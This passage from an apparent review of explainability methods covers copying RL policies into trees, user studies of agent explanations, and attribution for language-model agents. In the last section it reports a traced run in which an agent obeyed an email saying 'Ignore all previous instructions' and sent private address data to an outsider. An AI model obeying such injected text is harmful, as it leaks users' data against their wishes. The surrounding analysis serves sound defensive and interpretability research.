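4. Train a new copy on all the data so far, then repeat from step 2.

In a racing game, copies trained by plain imitation of a human driver kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps the driver recorded. With DAgger, the copy drives and the expert then labels each observation it encountered with the action the expert would have taken. The copy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of this. The labeling is tiring for a human expert but easy for a neural network, which can compute an action for any observation.

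DAgger wouldn't help the cart, though, because the obstacles it meets don't depend on how it drives. Ross and colleagues' analysis also shows that what matters is how often the copy errs and how much loss each error causes. Suppose the copy disagrees with the original on a fraction ε of the steps that the copy itself meets, and one wrong action adds at most u to the loss if the original takes over afterwards. The copy then loses at most uε per step on average. For the cart, u is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, so the limit is 10 per step, which is exactly what the one-question tree loses.

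### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use these costs to train better trees. Their method, VIPER, follows DAgger but samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the original policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy takes action a first and then continues as usual. The difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) is how much expected return is lost by making the worst possible mistake in that state.

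For the cart, this weight is 1,000 whenever an obstacle is near and 1 when the path is clear and the order is to go. It is 0 when the path is clear and the order is to wait, because driving without an order costs nothing. Another option is to give rare situations as much weight as common ones. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, do something similar by grouping the visited states into clusters and sampling equally from each. The table compares three simple copies of the cart's policy under all three weightings:

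| Copy | Agreement over visited steps | Agreement with all four situations equal | Agreement with VIPER's weights | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives whenever told to go | 99% | 75% | 51% | −9.51 |
| never drives | 51% | 75% | 98% | 0 |
| drives whenever the path is clear | 51% | 75% | 100% | 0.49 |

VIPER's weighting selects the copy that earns as much reward as the original. That copy is a good controller for this reward but a poor explanation of the original, because it ignores orders that the original obeys. Weighting mistakes by the reward they lose preserves the behaviour that affects reward, but someone who wants to understand the network may also care about its other behaviour.

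Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which choosing the copy that agrees most often with the original selects the wrong one, as it does here. One candidate differs from the original in a single step but earns no reward, while the other differs in all but one step and earns almost the maximum.

The weighting also makes trees much smaller. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger with plain agreement needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

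A very small tree can still be misleading. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and a tree with one question earned the maximum reward. This shows that the task is easy, but the network may still do something much more complicated.

### When fidelity and performance disagree

The cart's numbers are invented, but trained agents show the same mismatch. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) tested copies of agents for two Atari games. A logistic regression matched the original Ms. Pac-Man agent in 82.9% of actions but played badly, while a decision tree matched the original Road Runner agent in only 54.7% and slightly outperformed it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that copies with lower error didn't always perform better, which they attribute to drift.

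A copy can also perform as well as the network but behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied from a pole-balancing network kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes. The network pushed smoothly, but the tree switched rapidly between opposite forces. Someone who studied the tree would get the wrong idea of how the network balances the pole.

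### Copies of four gaits

The most detailed example is the four-legged robot of Acero and Li, who trained a separate network for each gait (walking, trotting, pacing and bounding), using about 205 hours of simulated experience per gait. They then made three kinds of copy:

- *Boosted trees* add up the outputs of many small decision trees.
- *Explainable boosting machines* are additive models with optional pair terms.
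- *Symbolic formulas* combine the observations through operations such as addition, multiplication and sines, with up to 90 terms per policy.

Each gait took only 10 minutes of simulated data, in 30 episodes of 20 seconds. Standard DAgger produced unstable gaits, so Acero and Li alternated between the network's actions and the copy's. The network supplied every action in the first four episodes, every second action in the next four, and only every eighth by the end.

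They measured fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a model that always predicts the average command:

| Copy | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Symbolic formula | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

The formulas soon failed on their own but worked well as long as the network took over often enough. The other two kinds of copy could run the robot alone for whole episodes, although they had never had sole control during training. The boosted trees scored over 10% higher than the network at walking, which is evidence that they behave differently from it.

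An R² of 0.954 leaves a typical error of about a fifth of the command's standard deviation. A high R² can also be easy to get when commands change slowly. If a joint's command followed a sine wave at two strides per second, and the robot received 50 commands per second, a copy that just repeated the previous command would have an R² of 0.94. But if that copy controlled the robot, the joint would never move. The real commands are probably less smooth, since the formulas could also have repeated the previous command and only reached an R² of about 0.7. It would still be useful to know how well this trivial copy does on the real commands.

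### What the copies show about the gaits

The explainable boosting machine offers both global and local explanations. One of its global curves shows how the height of the front left foot affects the command to the front left hip during a trot. A pair term for the same command combines the position of the hind right thigh with that thigh's previous command. The term is close to zero in most places, but it is positive when the previous command was positive and the position is negative, and negative in the opposite case. The term may detect when the thigh lags behind its command, which would make sense because diagonally opposite legs move together in a trot.

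To explain one action, Acero and Li list how much each curve and pair term contributes to a single hip command during pacing. They suggest such breakdowns could help investigators after a malfunction. The contributions add up exactly to the copy's command. If the network's command on that step differed from the copy's, the breakdown explains an action the robot never took, so an investigator should compare the two commands first.

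The boosted trees are less readable. Acero and Li show one small tree from the walking policy, which is easy to follow but contributes only one term to a long sum. To explain the whole policy, they use importance scores based on either the trees' branches or permutation. The two scores mostly agree on the top observation for each joint, usually a previous action. The stage of the gait, which a separate program tracks, often comes second.

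A high score for the network's previous action shows little about which sensors drive the gait. The network computed that action from earlier sensor readings, so the score may hide the influence of any of them. The previous dose raised a similar problem in Gross's sepsis policy. To find out which sensors matter, one would have to disturb each sensor over many steps and let the effects pass through the later actions.

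The explainable boosting machines and the boosted trees both fit the network well, but they ranked the observations differently. Acero and Li conclude that importance depends on the type of model. It may also depend on the type of score, since they used a different score for each. The two rankings can't both be the network's ranking, and Acero and Li don't compare either with attributions for the network itself.

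Brandenburger, Hoffmann and Charlish (2022), in *Co-Training an Observer and an Evading Target*, compare a network with a tree copied from it, for a simulated drone that tracks a vehicle on the ground. They computed gradients for the drone's network during one episode. The most important inputs were the time since the drone last detected the vehicle, the estimated distance to it, and the uncertainty of that estimate. They also fitted a tree to the network's actions on an even grid of observations. In the tree, the vehicle's direction and the drone's last turn were much more important, and distance didn't appear near the top.

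Brandenburger and colleagues expected the two to agree only partially, because the episode covers situations the drone often meets and the grid also covers unlikely ones. But gradients and tree questions also measure importance differently, which could explain some of the disagreement. Computing the gradients on the same grid would show how much of it comes from the choice of situations.

### Logic rules for each action

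A single fidelity score can hide large differences between actions, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* scores each action separately. Its method searches for the shortest set of if-then rules that fits an agent's recorded actions. A person first supplies the concepts that the rules may use, such as "a marked shelf lies to the north, at most one cell away".

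In one test, two simulated robots fetched marked shelves in a warehouse. One of the learned rules was to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a marked shelf is at most one cell to the north. The study measures fidelity by the activation rate, which is the share of the agent's actions that the rules also call for. The overall rate rose during training from about 8% to almost 30%, so even the final rules did not call for most of the actions the robots took.

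The rate for loading a shelf rose much more than the rates for moving and turning, which stayed nearly constant. According to the study, this is because movements are interchangeable, since three left turns equal one right turn, whereas nothing else can replace loading. When the researchers tested the rules on robots in larger warehouses, the rates fell, but the loading rate stayed fairly high.

The activation rate doesn't count the steps on which a rule prescribes an action that the agent doesn't take. The cart's network drives only when the order is to go, so the rule "drive if told to go" has a perfect activation rate for driving, even though a cart that followed it would also drive into obstacles. The search for rules penalises such errors, but the published rate wouldn't reveal any that remain. Reporting how often the agent follows each rule when it applies would reveal them.

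The study measures a feature's importance by its coverage, the share of all conditions in the rules that mention it. Over training, the coverage of the delivery point fell from 25% to 20%, while that of marked shelves rose. Coverage can also be calculated for each action, and the study uses these scores to conclude that "good" (marked) shelves matter most for loading. This conclusion is fairly well supported because the loading rules fit the agents best. The movement scores describe rules that the robots' behaviour rarely matches.

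As a further check, the researchers changed details in the rules, such as whether the robot is carrying a marked or an unmarked shelf, and measured how far the activation rate fell. It fell least when they changed the other robot's position, so they suggest dropping that concept. This tests whether the rules need the concept, but the network might still use the other robot's position in a way the rules failed to capture. Testing that would require hiding the other robot from the network.

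### Carrying a claim back to the network

Claims about how often something happens are the easiest to check. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of five simulated drones that search a grid for three targets. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of actions. Farooq and Iqbal calculated the trees' behaviour with a model checker, using simplified models of the neighbouring drones, then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes:

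| Outcome | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| drones always keep a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| drones capture a target together | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| drones capture all targets in time | 43.8% | 48.2% |

Fidelity alone could not have justified carrying over the collision figure. An episode has up to 200 steps, and in the worst case each step adds the full 2.1% disagreement rate to the risk. The upper limit on the probability of a collision is then 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

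The safety figures were close because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were near each other. Most (68%) occurred where at least three other drones were in communication range, which is where the messages are most complex. Anyone applying a claim about the copy to the original network should therefore measure fidelity in the situations that affect the claim, not just on average. Farooq and Iqbal also assume random starting positions, and they warn that drones that start in a cluster could behave differently.

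Matching a network's actions is not enough to show which inputs the network uses. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the networks in only 78.2% of actions when the trees used the 14 raw observations. The match rose to 97.9% when the researchers supplied 50 calculated features, such as the distance to the nearest target. That distance accounts for 18% of the questions in the trees, but this percentage doesn't measure how much the networks use any of their own inputs.

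A copy that perfectly matches the network in normal operation can still use different inputs. The cart's duplicate obstacle sensors, for example, agree unless one fails, so a tree that uses only the first sensor would match a network that uses only the second until a sensor failed. Using the copy to claim how the network would respond to an altered input therefore requires the two to match on altered inputs too.

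The final test has to be on the network itself, but even an inaccurate copy can save work by suggesting what to test. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues take a rule from a copy, mirror it (a rule for leaning left becomes one for leaning right, for example), and override the network with the mirrored rule wherever it applies. If the return rises, they have found a weakness in the network. For a simulated two-legged runner, 14% of attempts raised the return, by at most 2.9%. These results don't depend on the copy's fidelity, because the return comes from running the network with the change.

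### Running the copy instead

If the copy controls the robot, its explanation doesn't have to apply to the network. Acero and Li's curves would then be the policy, and the breakdown of a hip command would be exact for the command the robot receives. Low fidelity to the network would no longer be an objection, as long as the copy performs well and safely. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest using their rules this way, perhaps after further training in the environment.

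Bastani and colleagues show how different the two uses are. They copied a network for a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. A verifier then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. They added one question to the tree to fix this, ran the verifier again, and proved that the new tree never loses.

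The original network didn't have this fault, so the tree would have been a misleading explanation of the network. Bastani and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the network had other faults. The proof covers only the repaired tree, so anyone relying on the proof has to run that tree.

Replacing the network with a transparent copy has its own drawbacks. The pole-balancing tree's rapid switching could wear out a real motor, and some copies are too large to read. Bastani and colleagues' copy of a network for the two-legged runner had 9,757 nodes and received about 4% less reward than the original.

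## What do people learn about an agent from local and global explanations?

People can draw the wrong conclusions even from an accurate explanation. To find out whether they do, researchers show them explanations of an agent and then test what they have learned, for example by asking what the agent is trying to achieve.

Many of these experiments use strategy summaries, which are short clips or images of the agent acting in selected situations.

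### Choosing which situations to show

If we picked five of the warehouse cart's steps at random, there would be only a 10% chance that any of them included an obstacle, so most viewers wouldn't see what the cart does near one.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead select the states where the choice of action matters most. The importance of a state s is the gap between its best and worst action values:

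I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a.

Q(s, a) is again the expected return after action a. If the policy always picks the highest-valued action, the gap equals VIPER's sampling weight. For the cart, this weight is 1,000 near an obstacle and at most 1 elsewhere.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulation and keeps the states with the largest gaps. In the original experiments, it kept five states and showed each in a 40-step clip. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids near-duplicates by comparing each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replacing that state only if the new one is more important.

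A summary like this is a global explanation because it covers the policy's behaviour in many situations, but it scores states instead of observations. It can show that the cart stops at obstacles, but not whether the cart is responding to its obstacle sensor or its warning lamp.

The selection also doesn't show how common each situation is. Every clip of the cart might show it stopping for an obstacle, even though obstacles are near in only 2% of steps. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and recommend telling viewers how likely each state is.

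Another weakness is that the values are the agent's own estimates. A cart that had never learned that collisions are bad would assign similar values to its actions near an obstacle, so its summary would probably leave out its worst fault. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists other ways to select states, such as how often the agent visits them or how confident it is there. It also warns that summaries suit visual tasks better than tasks such as personal assistance.

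To test HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time and asked 40 people which of two agents they would want to play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. Clips from the start were most misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on.

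### Adding saliency maps

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn more when a summary also includes local explanations. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's ordinary points, one only received points for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

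The 133 participants saw five clips of each agent. The clips showed either randomly sampled states, which favour common situations, or states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw a green saliency map laid over the video.

This version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV used the gap between the best and second-best action values, rather than the lowest. The Atari controls include overlapping actions, such as "left" and "up-left", and the agents ignored some of them, so the lowest value was often arbitrary. A weakness of the new measure is that the gap is zero when two interchangeable actions tie for the best value, even if every other action would be fatal.

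In one task, participants described each agent's strategy and named up to three objects that mattered most to it. In the other, they chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

| What participants saw | Score for naming objects | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled states | 1.50 | 54% |
| Sampled states with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
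| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of states clearly mattered for naming objects. The effect size, a rank-biserial correlation, was 0.34 without saliency maps and 0.58 with them. A value of 0.34 means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would have the higher score about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. For choosing the better agent, the effect size was 0.30 without maps and 0.13 with them, and the 0.13 was not statistically significant.

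Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task. The largest gain came when people used sampled states to choose between agents (effect size 0.21, p = 0.06). But with the same states, the maps halved the score for naming objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement, but a two-sided test of this drop would give a p-value of about 0.07, so the maps may have done some harm.

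There was also weak evidence that maps improved the written descriptions of strategy when people saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (effect size 0.20, p = 0.09). Most of this gain came from people noting that the agent focused on the area around Pac-Man. The scoring key counted that as correct, but participants may have just been describing the map, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth about the agents' reasoning.

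Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons the maps helped so little. A heat map is hard to follow in a video, and most participants never mentioned the maps when they justified their answers. The maps also hardly depended on which action the agent chose.

People could also misread the maps. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because the highlighting was spread widely, which they took to mean that it considered more information. The wide spread actually meant that the agent had not yet learned which information mattered.

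### Showing the rewards behind a choice

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with a different local explanation. Reward decomposition splits the value of an action into one part for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the kinds of reward c.

The agent learns these parts separately and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose the cart has an order to go but an obstacle is near. Driving is worth 0 for following orders and −1,000 for collisions, while standing still is worth 0 for both. The decomposition shows that the cart stops to avoid a collision, but it doesn't show which sensor detected the obstacle.

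Septon and colleagues tested this with agents for a driving simulation and Pac-Man, and analysed answers from 127 people for driving and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants saw either sampled or HIGHLIGHTS states, with or without bar charts of the decomposed values. They then judged which of two rewards each agent valued more, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

The bar charts significantly improved answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pac-Man, and overall, adding it to the charts gave no significant further improvement. The combination may help when an agent's preferences are close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these were the success rates for judging its preferences:

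| | Sampled states | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without bar charts | 18% | 26% |
| With bar charts | 44% | 55% |

The confidence intervals for 44% and 55% overlap considerably, so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain.

Septon and colleagues think the charts worked better than saliency maps because they show what the agent expects to gain, whereas with a map people have to infer how a highlighted area affects the action. The charts also came with still images, which are easier to study than video. The agent uses the decomposed values to choose its actions, so they can't misrepresent that calculation the way a post hoc map might.

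The task also favoured the charts, because participants had to say which reward an agent valued more and the charts displayed those values directly. Septon and colleagues concede that the method may have been "too suited" to the task. A question about which objects the agent responds to might have favoured saliency maps.

The values determine the action, but they are predictions and can also be wrong about the future. The training method updates each part of the value separately. If it updates each part as though the agent will pursue only that part's reward from then on, the charts will show more reward than the agent will collect.

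### Satisfaction, prediction and justified trust

People who saw the bar charts gave better answers than people who watched summary videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Satisfaction is how helpful people say an explanation is, so it's a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict what the agent will do. Trust in an agent is justified if people rely on it where it performs well and don't rely on it where it performs badly. Asking people to choose the better of two agents tests only part of this, since both may be unsafe to use.

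Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured how far satisfaction and accuracy can diverge. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour in one situation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

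| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description in words almost as well as the video, but with the description they were right only about half as often. They rated the expected rewards lowest, but their answers were second most accurate with them, largely because only one goal involved negative rewards, which made that goal easy to recognise.

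With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers about the maps, and only 24% of those confident answers were correct.

*Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced SARFA, reported that people found its maps easier to interpret than earlier ones in studies with chess. The two results are compatible, because SARFA explains the next action and Towers and colleagues asked about a long-term goal. A saliency map could be perfectly faithful to the next action and still not help people identify the goal. It would also be useful to know how well people identify the goal from an ordinary video of the finished agent, which Towers and colleagues didn't test.

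An explanation can also be persuasive but false. People would probably like the one-question copy of the cart's network, which ignores obstacles, and they would do well with it on a prediction test that used typical steps. A good test must therefore include the rare situations that matter.

Satisfaction and accuracy sometimes improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations of how a team of agents divides its tasks improved people's predictions and their ratings. The evidence on trust is weaker. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports that its explanations could increase users' trust, which is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy, but its qualitative study had too few experts for statistical comparisons.

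### Do people notice the mistakes of a readable model?

Even a transparent policy, which people can read directly, isn't always easy to use. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared a visual display of decision-tree rules with a method that picks out "strategic states", such as doorways, through which many of the policy's likely paths pass. Participants had to tell whether a small Pac-Man agent was eating food or hunting the ghost. In the 32 responses analysed, they did significantly better with strategic states. They marked more than 25% of the tree explanations as unclear, compared with less than 5% of the strategic-state explanations.

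The largest study of transparency used a predictive model rather than a policy. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some people saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

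People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They were no more likely to follow its advice, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in this model than others did in the opaque eight-feature model, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who didn't. The effect was small. It accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in people's corrections in the first experiment and 3% in the second, according to the published test statistics.

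Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the error when there was no warning, but it made no significant difference when there was one.

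These participants were not experts, and they were pricing apartments, not inspecting a controller. An engineer looking for faults might use the coefficients very differently. The researchers themselves used the large bathroom coefficient to work out where the model would fail, and designed the unusual apartments accordingly.

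## How far do these methods reach when the policy is a language model?

The policies discussed so far observe a fixed set of sensors or a screen. An agent built on a language model observes text and acts by writing more text. One such action is a tool call, a short piece of text that makes another program search the web or send an email, for example. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat such an agent as a policy whose input is its whole history, which includes the user's messages, the results of tool calls, stored memories and the agent's own earlier reasoning.

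This complicates attribution. There is no fixed list of inputs, so someone has to decide whether to score words, sentences or whole messages. Some inputs are the policy's own earlier outputs, as with the walking robot's previous actions. An action consists of many tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. If a tool call has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 95%, the exact call has a probability of only 36%, even if every likely alternative would do the same thing. Removing a passage can also remove the agent's task, which leaves no comparable action to measure.

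### An instruction that acts through a note

Suppose a language model dispatches the warehouse cart. Its context contains three passages, in this order:

1. A manager's instruction: "Aisle 4 is closed today."
2. The model's own note: "I'll send everything through aisle 6."
3. A worker's message: "Send the cart to packing."

The model then calls the tool that drives the cart through aisle 6. Aisle 4 is shorter, so with only the worker's message, the model makes this call 10% of the time. If the instruction, the note or both are also present, it makes the call 90% of the time. Without the worker's message, it never makes the call.

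| Way of scoring | Instruction | Note | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reveal the passages in order | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Remove one passage and let the model rewrite its later notes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first two methods attribute the whole call to the last message, which explains why the cart moved but not why it avoided aisle 4. They give the instruction a score of zero because the note can take its place. Shapley values give the instruction a little credit, but they still treat the note as a separate input that would exist anyway. Only the last method shows how much the instruction mattered, because it accounts for the different note the model would have written without the instruction.

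### Scoring passages of the context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores sentences by removing many at once. It deletes a random subset of the context's sentences and computes the probability of the model's original response given the rest. After repeating this with other subsets, it converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)) and fits a linear model in which each sentence kept adds a fixed amount, which is its score. The method resembles LIME, but the fit also pushes most scores to zero, because only a few sentences usually matter to a given statement. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

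The model never writes a new response during this process, so the method needs little compute. To explain a later part of a response, the method also holds the earlier part fixed. If the dispatcher had written its note and its tool call in one response, ContextCite would keep the note in place while removing the instruction, so the instruction could get a low score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the compute needed for scoring by learning to predict the effects of removal from attention weights, but predicting the same effects better wouldn't solve this problem.

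Shapley-based methods can divide credit among larger units. *AgentSHAP* (2025) divides it among the agent's tools, and *SkillShapley* (2026) among the steps of a written procedure that the agent follows. Each subset of steps requires a new run of the agent, so these scores take far more computation than ContextCite's.

Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs with the same subset can give different outputs. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), Shapley scores then may not add up to the total. Storing one output for each subset and reusing it makes them add up again, but makes the model look less random than it is.

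### Tests on agents

Qian and colleagues use the second method in the table. They reveal the agent's history in its original order and score each part by how much it raises the log-probability of the action. They then score each sentence in the highest-scoring parts by removing it and by keeping only that sentence.

Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs of an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B. In one run, the user asked about an email that contained an instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The email scored highest, and the highest-scoring sentence within it began "Ignore all previous instructions". In another run, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund, which they traced to a memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. Nothing had failed in this run, so a tool that only looks for errors would have missed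 it.

Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed to each action. In 94% of cases, all five had marked the sentence that the method scored highest, compared with 81% for each of the two alternatives, ContextCite and removing single sentences. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference is probably two cases. The comparison measures agreement with human judgement, and the model may not have used the sentence that people thought was important.

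One run resembles the dispatcher example. A user reported heavy rain, and the agent updated its memory, then moved a delivery from the front door to the garage. The memory step scored highest, although the agent took that step because of the user's report.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, ran a much larger test with 1,351 agent runs. A language model labelled the main cause of one action in each run, and people reviewed the labels. The labelled cause was as many as 23 steps before the action. The method of revealing the history in order ranked this cause first for 62% of actions that served the user's task, 34% of unsafe actions and 15% of refusals, where it often ranked second instead.

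Removing one part at a time gave almost the opposite pattern. It found the cause of only 37% of the actions that served the user's task, but about 60% of unsafe actions in the two largest sets. Other text may rarely lead to the same unsafe action, so removing the malicious instruction stops it. Attribution methods therefore also disagree for language-model agents, and which one works better depends on the kind of action. Run length may explain some of the differences between groups, since runs in the first group typically had 6 parts and most refusals came from a set where runs typically had 18.

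### Tracing features inside the model

Scores for passages show which text matters, but not what the model does with it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) try to trace the steps between the text and the model's output. In each of a language model's many layers, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes the information at each position. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

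Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from millions of *features*, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. A feature here is an internal signal of the network, not an input. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*, a modestly faithful surrogate for the original. For an 18-layer language model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, although these excluded prompts on which the original was very confident.

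To explain one prompt, they make two adjustments so that the outputs match exactly. They freeze the attention patterns, so that each position draws on the same earlier positions as in the original run. They also add error terms, which are the differences between the MLPs' real outputs and the replacement's. With attention (and a rescaling step) frozen, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is simple:

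effect = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is a fixed weight for this prompt. The effects on a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph draws them as arrows that lead from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the next token. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

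The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the original model's features for a last digit of 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

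Such interventions are essential because the error terms make the outputs match even if the two models work differently. Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. The checks in the case studies were also fairly lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and used the layers where the change had the largest effect.

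Freezing attention can leave out the most interesting step. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature active on option B, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that information passes through the attention patterns. Error terms can hide just as much. When the model was given a garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

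In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Tool calls would be even harder to explain, because each graph covers only one token. A graph for the "6" in the dispatcher's call might lead back to the words of the note, but explaining why the model wrote that note would take more graphs. Researchers outside Anthropic can now try this on open models with the library from *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

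### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph is a local explanation. Its attention patterns and error terms come from a single prompt, and another prompt with the same answer may involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

The replacement model also contains weights between features that are the same for every prompt, which could in principle provide a global explanation. The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share the same channels, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight has no effect on anything the model does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescale each weight V by how active the two features are together on a large sample of text:

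rescaled weight = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where E is the average over the sample. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But the weights now depend on the choice of text, much as the importance of the cart's obstacle sensor depended on how often obstacles were near.

Rescaling also hides inhibition between features. Suppose the cart's controller were a network in which an "obstacle" feature always switches off a "drive" feature. The two would never be active together, so the rescaled weight between them would be zero, even though this connection prevents every collision.

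The approach worked best on a narrow task, adding two numbers below 100. Most connections among features active on these sums were easy to interpret, even without rescaling. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for a result that ends in 5. Elsewhere, Ameisen and colleagues found the global connections hard to understand, partly because these weights leave out everything that passes through attention.

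### Robots that take written instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images, a written instruction and readings such as the arm's position. Researchers can hide part of the image and see whether the robot still completes its task.

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, tested saliency maps that combine attention with gradients by hiding parts of the image. On 50 simulated tasks, hiding the 10% of the image with the highest scores cut the success rate to 18.8%, compared with 65.8% when they hid random patches. When they instead hid the regions scored highest by maps based only on attention in the early layers, the success rate was 35.4%. The maps found regions that the policy needed.

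However, which map looks best depends on the test. When Agrawal and colleagues measured only the change in the planned actions, without having the robot carry them out, an attention-only map did slightly better on the same tasks. On a second set of tasks, LIBERO, hiding the top 10% of the attention-only map also did more damage in full runs. The researchers had tuned their own method's settings for full runs but not the attention-only method's, so tuning may explain part of their large lead on the first set.

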